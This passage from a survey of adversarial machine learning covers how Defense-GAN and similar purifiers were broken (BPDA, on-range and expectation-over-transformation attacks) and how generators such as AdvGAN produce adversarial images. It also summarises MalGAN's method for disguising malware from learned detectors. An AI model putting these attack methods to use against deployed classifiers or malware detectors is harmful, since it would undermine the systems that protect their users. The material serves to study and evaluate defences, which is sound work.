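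On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under white-box FGSM ranged from 62.9 to 89.6 percent, compared with 74.7 to 93.4 percent on clean images without a defence. Defense-GAN was also tested on classifying gender in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, which were cropped and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. It kept accuracy between 91.4 and 92.6 percent under FGSM and between 74.7 and 82.1 percent under CW. Guessing at random between the two classes would be right about half the time.

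The number of steps and starts strongly affects accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent for another MNIST classifier, model F, under a black-box FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3.

| Steps $L$ | Starts $R$ | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7 | 79.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3 | 89.5 |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6 | 90.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4 | 53.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 95.2 | 82.0 |
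| 100 | 20 | 99.7 | 94.6 |

With a single start, the search often gets stuck at a poor match, and the classifier mislabels almost 30 percent of clean images. Extra starts improve accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Extra steps keep improving accuracy on clean images, but accuracy on attacked images begins to fall somewhere after 400 steps. By then the search has started to reproduce parts of the perturbation along with the digit. The generator's range therefore contains images that carry some of the noise, and Defense-GAN's protection depends partly on stopping the search before it reaches them. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ and $R$ may be difficult to tune without knowing the attack.

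The search is also slow. On one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, 200 steps from 10 starting points took about two thirds of a second per image, so processing MNIST's 10,000 test images one at a time would take nearly two hours. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Extra starting points add less time because they can run in parallel.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

If clean images lie near the range and attacked ones lie further away, the distance left over after projection can reveal an attack. Samangouei's group proposed to flag an image whenever

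$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 > \theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$. They tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by comparing clean test images with FGSM versions of them. Detection worked well when the search had many steps and, above all, many starts, since a poor search leaves a large error on clean images too. It became difficult at small budgets, where a threshold low enough to catch the attacks also flags many clean images.

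The two-pixel example suggests that an attacker who knows the generator would move the input along the line. The detector would flag $(1.3, 0.7)$, which lies 0.42 from the line, but not $(1.3, 1.3)$, which lies on the line and has no reconstruction error. The perturbations that projection removes least are also the hardest for this detector to catch. FGSM images made on a substitute classifier do not test the detector against such perturbations, because the substitute contains no information about the generator.

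### A weaker attacker with better results

The group's own measurements give reason for caution. The table shows model A's accuracy, in percent, when Defense-GAN processes its inputs first. Every attack used FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The black-box attackers generated their images using substitute networks B and E.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 98.8 | 87.9 |
| Black-box FGSM, substitute B | 93.1 | 58.6 |
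| Black-box FGSM, substitute E | 91.4 | 47.9 |

White-box accuracy is higher than black-box accuracy by 6 or 7 points on MNIST and by 29 to 40 points on Fashion-MNIST. This is a sign of gradient masking, because an attacker who knows every weight could run the black-box attack instead. The other three classifiers show the same pattern on both datasets.

Samangouei and colleagues attribute the low black-box figures on Fashion-MNIST to the size of the perturbation, which makes some of the images hard even for a person to recognise. But the white-box images had the same perturbation limit, so this cannot explain the gap between the black-box and white-box figures.

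The CW results are also suspicious because CW has no limit on distortion and should eventually fool any classifier. Athalye and colleagues note that it succeeded on at most 30 percent of images for the most vulnerable model and on fewer than 5 percent for the strongest. They concluded that the attack had computed its gradients in a way that broke them. The attack may also have been weak even without the defense. It ran for 100 iterations with a fixed weight $c$ and left the undefended model A with 14.1 percent accuracy on MNIST, although other groups' CW attacks had reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to zero.

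The trouble with the gradients comes from the search loop. Each of its steps updates the code by

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \alpha\,\nabla_z \|G(z_t) - x\|_2^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Differentiating this with respect to the input image gives

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x} = \big(I - \alpha H_t\big)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} + 2\alpha\, J_G(z_t)^{\top}$$

where $J_G$ records how the generated image changes with the code and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reconstruction error. To attack the whole system, an attacker can unroll the loop, which means treating its 200 steps as 200 layers of one deep network. The contribution of an early step then passes through nearly 200 matrices of the form $I - \alpha H_t$. If they mostly shrink what they multiply, the contribution vanishes. If some of them stretch it, it can explode.

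Samangouei's group counted this difficulty as a strength of the defence, citing model A's accuracy under white-box FGSM, which was 98.8 percent with a 200-step search but only 94.7 percent with 25 steps. However, a 25-step search also reconstructs clean images less well, as the results for model F show, so much of that difference may be unrelated to the attack.

### BPDA, or approximating the backward pass

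Athalye and colleagues got around such loops with a method they named backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). An attack alternates between a forward pass, which computes the system's output for the current image, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient for the next step. BPDA runs the real defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the loop with a similar function that has a usable derivative.

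For a purifier the replacement can be very simple. A purifier $g$ should return an image close to its input, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat it as the identity function, which has a derivative of 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker purifies the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye's group used the approximation in both passes, the attack on some defences became far weaker or failed completely.

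PixelDefend, another purifier from the same conference, uses a different kind of generative model to move an image towards a more probable one nearby. Its designers had claimed 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, but BPDA cut this to 9 percent. BPDA was less effective against Defense-GAN, reducing its accuracy on MNIST to 55 percent. Athalye's group used MNIST because nobody had claimed that Defense-GAN was secure on CIFAR-10.

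For that figure, the group measured distortion as the L2 distance divided by the number of pixels, and reported a maximum of 0.0051 for the successful attacks. Multiplying by the 784 pixels gives an L2 distance of about 4.0. That is large, since perturbations averaging 1.45 fooled an ordinary, undefended MNIST classifier. But it is smaller than the 8.4 that FGSM can reach at a budget of 0.3, and Defense-GAN's designers had claimed robustness to that attack.

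The two-pixel example shows how the identity shortcut can weaken an attack. After projection, the score rises fastest when both pixels increase together, but BPDA follows the classifier's own gradient, $(2, -1)$. About a third of each step runs along the line, so the attack still succeeds, but at an L2 distance of 0.89, more than three times the distance required when following the true gradient. If the attacker takes the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, each step becomes a multiple of $(1, -1)$, and projection cancels it completely.

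*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a later study of other purifiers, supports the same conclusion. It compared how they respond to clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, and BPDA with the identity shortcut is effective against them. Purifiers built on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it, make larger structured changes even to clean images, and the shortcut works much less well against them. Defense-GAN discards its input and builds a new picture from a short code, so it may have kept 55 percent accuracy because the identity function was a poor approximation of its search. If so, the figure reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

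### Adversarial examples inside the range

Athalye's group also tried to avoid the search loop altogether. A perfect projector leaves an image alone if it is already in the range. The attacker can therefore look for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, by minimising

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

over the code $z$, where $\ell$ is a penalty that falls as the classifier becomes more wrong. The first term keeps the generated image close to the clean one. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes.

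This attack succeeded on every image, with a mean normalised distortion of 0.0027, or about 2.1 in unnormalised L2. That is less than 1.5 times the distortion needed to fool the undefended classifier. The group therefore reported 0% accuracy for the principle behind Defense-GAN.

The attack failed against the real Defense-GAN because the defence's search for a matching code is imperfect. Even when the generator can produce the input image exactly, gradient descent from random starts usually ends at a slightly different code, and the slightly different image it produces is often no longer adversarial. At a conference in 2018, Carlini named the complete defeat of Defense-GAN as an open challenge.

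Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met that challenge. They began with a more general attack in which the attacker does not start from a real image at all, but chooses two codes, $z$ and $z'$, whose images are close together and whose labels differ. They call it the overpowered attack:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

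Here $\ell$ measures how much the classifier's two outputs differ, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $\eta$ is the reconstruction error above which the defence rejects an image.

The bound follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the defence accepts both a real image $x$ and a perturbed copy $x'$ at most $\varepsilon$ away. It replaces each with a generated image at most $\eta$ away, so the distance between the two generated images, going through $x$ and $x'$, is at most $\eta + \varepsilon + \eta$. Every successful attack on the defended system therefore corresponds to a pair that the overpowered attack could find. This holds even if the search returns a poor match, as long as it is within $\eta$. If even the worst pair causes little disagreement, the defence is safe. Finding a pair that causes large disagreement proves less, because neither image need resemble a real one.

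For that reason Jalal's group had to modify the attack before using it on Defense-GAN. They took each real test image $x$, with correct label $y$, and looked for a single code whose image stayed within the earlier budget:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\ell_y\!\left(f\!\left(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right)\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

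The loss $\ell_y$ is the classifier's score for the best wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The vector $\tau$ is random noise, which the formula scales to length $\sigma$. At every step, the attack averages over 100 draws of $\tau$, a technique called expectation over transformation. This favours images that remain adversarial after a small random displacement, so slight differences in the picture that Defense-GAN's search returns no longer matter much. The attack starts from the code nearest to the clean image and enforces the budget with a multiplier that it adjusts as it runs.

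Defense-GAN's accuracy on the MNIST test set fell to 3 percent with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, in which each search takes 20,000 steps from 20 starts. With the original 200 steps and 10 starts, the search is less precise and its results vary more from run to run. Jalal's group therefore tried several larger values of $\sigma$ for each image, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

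These figures apply to an L2 distance of about 4.0. They show that the 99 percent accuracy in the original tests came from weak attacks, but projection may still make attacks on MNIST moderately harder. The on-range examples of 2018 used somewhat larger perturbations than those that fooled the bare classifier, just as the defended system in the two-pixel example took a larger perturbation to fool.

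The attacks of 2018 and 2019 both take many steps, and together they largely settled how well Defense-GAN resists multi-step attacks on MNIST. In 2021, Baytaş and Deb's *Robustness-via-Synthesis* still described Defense-GAN's effectiveness against such attacks as unclear, because its designers had tested only FGSM and CW.

### Moving the repair into the classifier

If the classifier makes mistakes inside the range, one remedy is to train it there. Jalal and colleagues propose a version of adversarial training in which the overpowered attack supplies the worst cases:

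$$\min_\theta \;\; \mu \max_{\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \,\le\, 2\eta+2\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\, f_\theta(G(z'))\big) \;+\; (1-\mu)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The first term penalises the classifier for giving different outputs for two nearby generated images, the second is the ordinary training loss, and the weight $\mu$ balances them. The allowed distance is slightly larger than before because a perturbed image may now lie up to $\eta + \varepsilon$ from the generator's range. The maximisation is over pairs of short codes, a smaller space than that of all pixel changes, and it isn't confined to the neighbourhood of the training images.

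For MNIST, the group used a simpler alternating procedure, starting from a classifier trained with PGD at an L2 budget of 1.5. They found 50 adversarial pairs, made one small update that penalised disagreement on them, and returned to PGD training for five passes through the data. They repeated this cycle about ten times. The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), another kind of generative model, so the best results in the paper do not come from a GAN. The table gives accuracy in percent under white-box PGD with 40 steps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training from 2019.

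| L2 budget | PGD training | TRADES | With overpowered attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9 | 91.9 | 96.3 |
| 2.5 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 95.2 |

The group suggests that the extra pairs help because, with ordinary PGD training, the classifier eventually resists every attack on the training images while its accuracy on attacked test images stops improving at about 90 percent. Pairs from the generator disturb the classifier where there are no training images. Too many pairs do harm because the classifier learns the generator's quirks and may end up guessing at random on real digits.

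Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowers the accuracy of the classifier in the second row by only 1 point, compared with 14 and 22 points for the other two, even though its training never went beyond 1.5. Jalal and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but it could also be a sign of gradient masking, because an attack that gains almost nothing from a much larger budget may have stopped working. Increasing PGD from 40 to 100 steps barely changed the results, but this doesn't rule out masking, since both versions follow the same gradients. A black-box attack, or one that searched the generator's range around test images, would be a better check.

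The evidence on CelebA is weaker. The share of valid pairs found by the overpowered attack that received different gender labels fell from 57 percent before the extra training to 22 percent afterwards. But none of the original pairs received different labels once the images had passed through the full defence, again because the projection is imperfect. Some faces also showed features of both classes, such as a trace of facial hair, so it is unclear whether a change of label is a mistake for them.

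### Would a better generator close the gap?

*Defense-GAN* warned that its defence would suffer if the GAN was poorly trained, and GANs have improved since 2018. *OTAD* (2024), which proposes a different defence, also links the effectiveness of purification to the quality of the generative model. On this view, the attacks on Defense-GAN revealed the weakness of an early WGAN but did not discredit the idea of projection.

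The argument is right about clean accuracy, because a generator that cannot reproduce an image cannot preserve its label. Defense-GAN reports results only for digits, clothes and small cropped faces, and more varied photographs would need a more capable generator.

The argument is much weaker against adaptive attacks. The 2018 on-range attack already assumed a perfect projector, and it succeeded every time. Better projection would have helped that attack, because the attacker's image would have reached the classifier unchanged. A more expressive generator also has a larger range, which leaves room for more perturbations. In the extreme case, a generator that could produce any image would leave every adversarial example unchanged.

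A better generator could exclude unnatural images. If its range contained only realistic pictures, an attacker would have to find one close to the original that the classifier gets wrong. Whether such pictures exist depends on the classifier. *OTAD* makes the related point that an attacker can still use the gradients of the generative process to construct adversarial examples that purification will not remove.

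*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) describes Cowboy, which uses the GAN's discriminator to detect adversarial images and adds the discriminator's score to the projection objective, so the search favours reconstructions that look real as well as ones that match the input. This could exclude parts of the generator's range that no real image resembles. However, the discriminator was trained to recognise bad generated images, and it may score an adversarial example as real.

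The most direct test of the reply replaces the GAN with a stronger model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, present CMAP, which also searches for a latent code that reproduces the input. Its generator is a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can turn a code into a good image in one step. They rejected GANs because optimising a GAN's latent code often produced blurred or semantically unclear images.

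CMAP optimises several codes at once to minimise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\|G(z_i) - x\|_1 - \alpha\,\mathrm{SSIM}\big(G(z_i), x\big)\Big) + \beta\, L_d(z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

SSIM measures the structural similarity between two images, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The term $L_d$ keeps the mean and variance of the codes close to those of the random codes the model normally receives. The classifier then labels all the reconstructions, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

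The group added $L_d$ because the reconstruction begins to fit the adversarial noise if the search runs too long, a problem Defense-GAN also had. With enough steps, the reconstruction can become identical to the attacked image. A stronger generator therefore needs an extra constraint to stop it from reproducing the perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Yang and colleagues report robust accuracy up to 18.7 points above the best earlier methods under PGD with expectation over transformation, and up to 6.5 points above them under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. They also designed an attack specifically for CMAP, a step Defense-GAN's designers did not take, and report that the defence withstood it. But they repeat an argument from 2018 that the codes' place in the computation makes the defence difficult for gradient-based attacks to target. Defense-GAN had the same property, and Jalal's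 group broke it by searching the codes directly and allowing for the noise in the projection.

BPDA is still commonly the main test for purifiers that depend on optimisation. *PurSAMERE* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate such a purifier on CIFAR-10 because the purifier's iterative procedure is not readily differentiable, and averages over random draws in some of the tests. Defense-GAN kept 55 percent accuracy under BPDA but 3 percent under an attack built around its generator, though both attacks used the same dataset and distortion limit.

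## Generators that produce attacks

The attacks that defeated APE-GAN and Defense-GAN ran a new search for every image. An attack generator does most of that computation during training.

AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues presented in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), outputs a perturbation for whatever image it receives. Generative models can also attack without adding a perturbation. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), Zhao, Dua and Singh searched a GAN's latent codes for a misclassified picture that resembles a given one. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Shu and colleagues synthesised misclassified pictures from scratch.

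| | Perturbation | Search near an image | Synthesis from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AdvGAN | Zhao and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
| Starting point | A real image | The latent code of a real image | A random code and a chosen label |
| Limit on the attacker | A budget for pixel changes | The new code must be as close as possible to the old one | People must still recognise the intended class |
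| Reason to think the true label is unchanged | The change is small | The codes are close | People label the result |

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

A network can learn to perturb images without a discriminator. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network $g$ that takes an image $x$ and outputs an altered version of it. Their loss has two parts:

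$$\beta\, L_2\big(g(x),\, x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\, r(f(x), t)\big)$$

The first part keeps the altered image close to the original. The second pushes the classifier's output $f(g(x))$ towards a list of class probabilities in which the attacker's chosen label $t$ ranks first. The function $r$ builds this list from the classifier's original output by raising the probability of $t$ to 1.5 times the previous maximum, then rescaling the list to sum to 1. The other classes keep their order. If the original is a 3 and the target is 7, the classifier should rank 7 first and 3 second. Requiring only a small change in the output was meant to keep the change to the image small.

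On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained ten networks, one for each target digit. With one of their designs, the average success rate rose from 66.6 to 91.4 percent as they lowered $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001, but the digits became visibly more distorted. They set no fixed perturbation budget, so these rates are hard to compare with those of FGSM or PGD.

The attacks transferred poorly. Networks that fooled their own target 82.5 percent of the time fooled four other classifiers between 7.7 and 28.9 percent of the time. One of the four differed from the target only in its random initial weights, yet the success rate on it was 15.7 percent. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on two unseen classifiers to between 35 and 70 percent.

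On ImageNet, a network trained to make a classifier output the label "soccer ball" added roughly the same faint ball to every photograph. It had learned close to a universal perturbation, even though it could have produced a different one for each image. Akhtar and Mian describe a similar attacker network by Hayes and Danezis, which reduced a classifier's accuracy from 99.4 to 0.77 percent on MNIST and from 91.4 to 6.8 percent on CIFAR-10.

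### How AdvGAN learns

AdvGAN adds a discriminator. Its generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, and both the discriminator $D$ and the target classifier $f$ then receive the sum $x + G(x)$. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and the three losses are

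$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_f\big(x+G(x),\, t\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The fooling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label $t$. Xiao and colleagues used the penalty from the Carlini-Wagner attack for $\ell_f$, set so that it stops falling once $t$ scores slightly higher than every other label.

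The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ expresses the usual GAN contest, with perturbed images in place of generated ones.

The hinge loss is zero while the perturbation's L2 norm is below $c$ and grows as the norm rises above it. This penalizes large perturbations but doesn't rule them out, so the experiments also limited the L-infinity norm to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10.

Training the generator requires the target's weights, because the gradient of the fooling loss must pass through the classifier to reach the generator. After training, the attacker no longer needs the target. Xiao and colleagues call this a semi-white-box attack. FGSM and PGD, however, need the target's gradients for every new image. But the generator learns the weaknesses of only one set of weights, so if the defender retrains the classifier, the attacker must train again or hope that the old perturbations transfer.

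### Speed, realism and the discriminator

AdvGAN needed less than 0.01 seconds to produce 1,000 adversarial examples. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and a Carlini-Wagner-style optimisation attack took more than three hours. These times exclude training the generator, so AdvGAN saves time only for an attacker with many images to perturb.

Xiao and colleagues also tested how much each part of the loss contributes, using MNIST and a budget of 0.3. The full loss had a success rate of 98.3 percent. Removing the discriminator lowered the rate to 91.1 percent, and also replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on the perturbation's length, similar to Baluja and Fischer's, lowered it to 86.2 percent. The plain penalty pulls every perturbation towards zero, whereas the hinge lets the generator use its whole budget, which may explain the second drop.

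It is less clear why a discriminator that rewards realism would make the attack more successful. In a different experiment, *NODE-AdvGAN* (Xie, Wu and He, 2024) varied the weights of the same three losses on CIFAR-10. A heavier fooling loss raised the success rate, while the discriminator and hinge losses mainly kept the images similar to the originals. The 7-point gain on MNIST may therefore depend on the dataset or on how the weights were set.

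To measure realism, Xiao and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 with 100 photographs, each with a random wrong label as its target. All the attacks succeeded. Fifty online workers then saw pairs of original and attacked images for two seconds each and chose the more realistic one. They chose the attacked image in 49.4 percent of 500 trials, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

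The perturbations in that study were tiny, with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about two and a half of an image file's 256 brightness levels. The workers did not judge FGSM or Carlini-Wagner images with perturbations of the same size, and they might well have missed those changes too. The study shows that AdvGAN can fool an undefended ImageNet classifier without people noticing, but it does not show that the discriminator is the reason.

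### Attacking through a copy

An attacker who cannot obtain the target's weights can train the generator against a distilled copy, a local network trained to reproduce the target's outputs.

A copy trained only on ordinary images may classify perturbed images differently from the target. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternated between training the generator against the current copy and updating the copy with the target's outputs on the new adversarial images. The table gives success rates in percent for a fixed copy and for one updated this way.

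| Target | Fixed copy | Updated copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7 | 93.4 |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3 | 81.8 |

The fixed copy worked best against model C, which had the same architecture. Updating the copy helps most where it differs from the target. The generator still learns only from the copy, so its perturbations have to transfer to the target, although Xiao and colleagues write that this attack does not depend on transferability. The extra queries make transfer much more likely, and a service that limits or monitors queries would be harder to attack.

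A similar scheme had already appeared in computer security. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) presented MalGAN, which disguises malicious programs from a machine-learning detector. The altered program has to keep working, but visual similarity is irrelevant because nobody needs to look at it.

MalGAN represents a program as a list of 160 zeros and ones that records which system functions it calls. Deleting a call could break the program, so the generator may only add calls:

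$$m' = m \lor o$$

Here $m$ is the original list, $o$ is the generator's output after rounding to zeros and ones, and $\lor$ gives a 1 wherever either list has a 1. A substitute detector learns from the real detector's classifications and provides the gradients for training the generator.

Hu and Tan tried six types of detector. Each caught between 92 and 96 percent of unmodified test malware but at most 0.2 percent of MalGAN's disguised versions. When the detector and MalGAN were trained on different programs, the highest detection rate was still only about 2 percent. Retraining the detector on the disguised malware brought detection back to 100 percent, but training MalGAN for one more pass reduced it to zero. This happened in all ten rounds they tried. Hu and Tan altered lists of features, not the programs themselves, so they did not confirm that the disguised malware would run.

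### AdvGAN against adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN's images on classifiers that had undergone adversarial training with FGSM examples, with multi-step examples as in Mądry's method, or with FGSM examples taken partly from other networks. The success rate fell to between 5.6 and 12.6 percent on most of the MNIST networks, with a maximum of 18.7 percent, and to between 13.9 and 29.5 percent on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN still had a higher success rate than FGSM and the optimisation attack in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and FGSM had the highest rate in the other.

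The attacker in this test did not know about the defence, so the generator was trained against an ordinary version of each classifier and its images were then tested on the defended version. The rates therefore measure only how well the attacks transfer, and an attacker who trained the generator on the defended network could do better. AdvGAN and the optimisation attack may also have transferred less well than they could, because both stopped raising the wrong label's score once it was narrowly the highest.

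A public challenge set up by Mądry's group produced a more informative result. The group published an adversarially trained MNIST network and invited attacks within an L-infinity limit of 0.3. Here the generator could train against the defended network itself. The table gives the network's accuracy under each white-box attack, with the lower figure used where Xiao and colleagues report two.

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
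|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.23 |
| PGD | 93.66 |
| Optimisation attack | 91.69 |
| AdvGAN | 88.93 |

In the black-box part of the challenge, AdvGAN left the network with 92.76 percent accuracy, which Xiao and colleagues report as first place.

AdvGAN took first place because no other submitted attack did more damage, but the network still classified almost nine in ten attacked images correctly. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.4 percent, so the best white-box attack in the table lowered it by less than 10 points. Adaptive attacks did far more damage to APE-GAN and Defense-GAN.

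AdvGAN barely changed the estimate of the network's robustness. The strongest attacks that Mądry's group ran in 2017 had already reduced such a network's accuracy to 89.3 percent, less than half a point above AdvGAN's result. The challenge is therefore better evidence for adversarial training than for attack generators, though it does show that a single forward pass can match or beat some multi-step searches on this network.

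### Later versions of AdvGAN

*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) changed the generator's input to random noise and features from the target network's last convolutional layer. From these, the generator outputs a complete adversarial image. The idea is that these features are easier to disturb than pixels. On undefended networks, the attack success rate rose only slightly, from 97.9 to 98.4 percent on MNIST and from 94.7 to 97.2 percent on a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

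The improvement looks larger on adversarially trained networks, where AdvGAN++ succeeded between 20.0 and 43.2 percent of the time, although the attacker was again unaware of the defence. Mangla and colleagues give no numerical limit on the changes to their images, so larger changes may account for some of the gain. The generator also needs features from the target's layers for every new image, so the attacker has to keep a copy of most of the target and loses the main convenience of a semi-white-box attack.

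NODE-AdvGAN, from December 2024, brings back some of the step-by-step character of PGD. Xie and colleagues noticed that iterative attacks resemble numerical solutions of a differential equation, with the image moving a little at each step in a direction that a hand-written rule determines. They replaced the rule with a neural network $F$ that learns the direction:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = F(t, v), \qquad v(0) = x, \qquad v(T) = x_{\text{adv}}$$

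The generator applies a six-layer network five times in succession. It trains with AdvGAN's losses and needs no gradients from the target when generating attacks.

Xie and colleagues compared it with several iterative versions of FGSM. I-FGSM repeats the basic step ten times, MI-FGSM adds momentum from earlier steps, and NI-FGSM also computes the gradient a step ahead in the current direction. The table shows success rates in percent on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, with an L-infinity budget of 15/255 and full access to the target.

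| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 90.5 | 91.8 | 69.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 90.3 | 97.5 | 72.7 |
| AdvGAN | 97.1 | 86.9 | 74.7 |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5 | 89.4 | 87.1 |

NODE-AdvGAN beats the original AdvGAN on all three networks but loses to both I-FGSM and NI-FGSM on ResNet34. I-FGSM also stays closer to the original images on every network, with a structural similarity of about 0.94, compared with 0.86 or 0.87 for NODE-AdvGAN. These figures do not support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that their models improve on gradient-based attacks in every setting.

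The iterative attacks also look weaker than they should be. A budget of 15/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 3.3 on a CIFAR-10 image. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner fooled undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers with average distances of only 0.3 to 0.4. The networks were different, but ten steps of I-FGSM succeeded just 69 percent of the time with a much larger budget, which suggests that the attack fell well short of the best possible. Comparing the generators with the Carlini-Wagner attack or a longer PGD search would test more fairly whether they can match iterative attacks in strength.

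NODE-AdvGAN generates attacks faster than FGSM and I-FGSM but more slowly than AdvGAN. For 10,000 images, AdvGAN took 0.12 seconds, NODE-AdvGAN 1.08, FGSM 2.60 and I-FGSM 17.10. These times exclude training the generators.

When transferred to DenseNet121, AdvGAN's perturbations for VGG16 succeeded only 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.0 percent for MI-FGSM, so the generator had specialised in its own target, as Baluja and Fischer's networks had. Xie and colleagues then limited NODE-AdvGAN's perturbations to 10/255 during training and used the full 15/255 only for the attack. Success on DenseNet121 rose from 40.6 to 65.9 percent. They suggest that a tighter limit forces the generator to learn features that many classifiers share. But they chose 10/255 by measuring transfer to three networks that are also among the final test targets, and a real black-box attacker would not have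 that information.

### Searching near an image

Zhao and colleagues argued that adversarial noise looks unlike anything a classifier would receive in ordinary use, so people learn little from it about when the classifier will fail. They wanted misclassified images that differ from the original in ways a person could describe, such as a thicker stroke.

Their method uses a Wasserstein GAN with generator $G$ and a second network, the inverter $I$, which learns to turn an image into a latent code that reproduces it. The natural adversarial example for an image $x$ is then $G(z^*)$, where

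$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x)$$

The attacker looks for the code closest to $I(x)$, the code of $x$, that generates an image the classifier labels differently from $x$. The attacker samples thousands of codes around $I(x)$, generates their images and sends them to the classifier, widening the search until a label changes. A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it. Neither version uses gradients, so the method also works on a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees, which FGSM cannot attack directly. With a suitable generator, the method can search for sentences as well as images.

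The changes are easy to interpret. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made the classifier LeNet label it a 3. On photographs of churches and towers, the search sharpened roofs and narrowed buildings.

Zhao and colleagues proposed the distance between the two codes as a measure of robustness. Over 100 MNIST images, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5 percent accuracy and 1.61 for a LeNet with 98.7 percent. Across 80 neural networks, the more accurate ones also tended to need larger changes.

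That correlation may have a simple cause. A perfect classifier would change its label only when the picture had really become another digit, and the search would still return that picture as an adversarial example. The method therefore cannot distinguish a classifier's mistake from a real change of class. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve the class, and that they sometimes saw large changes alter it. In some of their church and tower images, a tree turns into a tower.

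Their user study did not settle the matter, because its questions were about naturalness and similarity to the original, not which digit the image showed. The study used 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question. Participants judged 88 percent of the images that fooled the random forest to look handwritten, and 71 percent of those that fooled LeNet. In 78 percent of responses, they found the changes more natural than those made by FGSM.

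### Images made from scratch

Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people recognise but the classifier labels differently. It does not have to resemble an existing image. In their example, an attacker could manufacture a new stop sign whose font or size fools the classifier while drivers still recognise it, instead of putting stickers on an existing sign.

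Taken literally, the definition includes every ordinary mistake a classifier makes on a test image. What Song and colleagues add is a way to find such mistakes on purpose and in large numbers. They use an AC-GAN, a GAN whose generator $g(z, y)$ takes a label $y$ as well as a latent code $z$, and which includes an auxiliary classifier $c$ that learns to recognise the labels. The attacker picks the class $y_s$ that people should see and the wrong label $y_t$ that the target $f$ should output, then draws a random code $z^0$ and minimises

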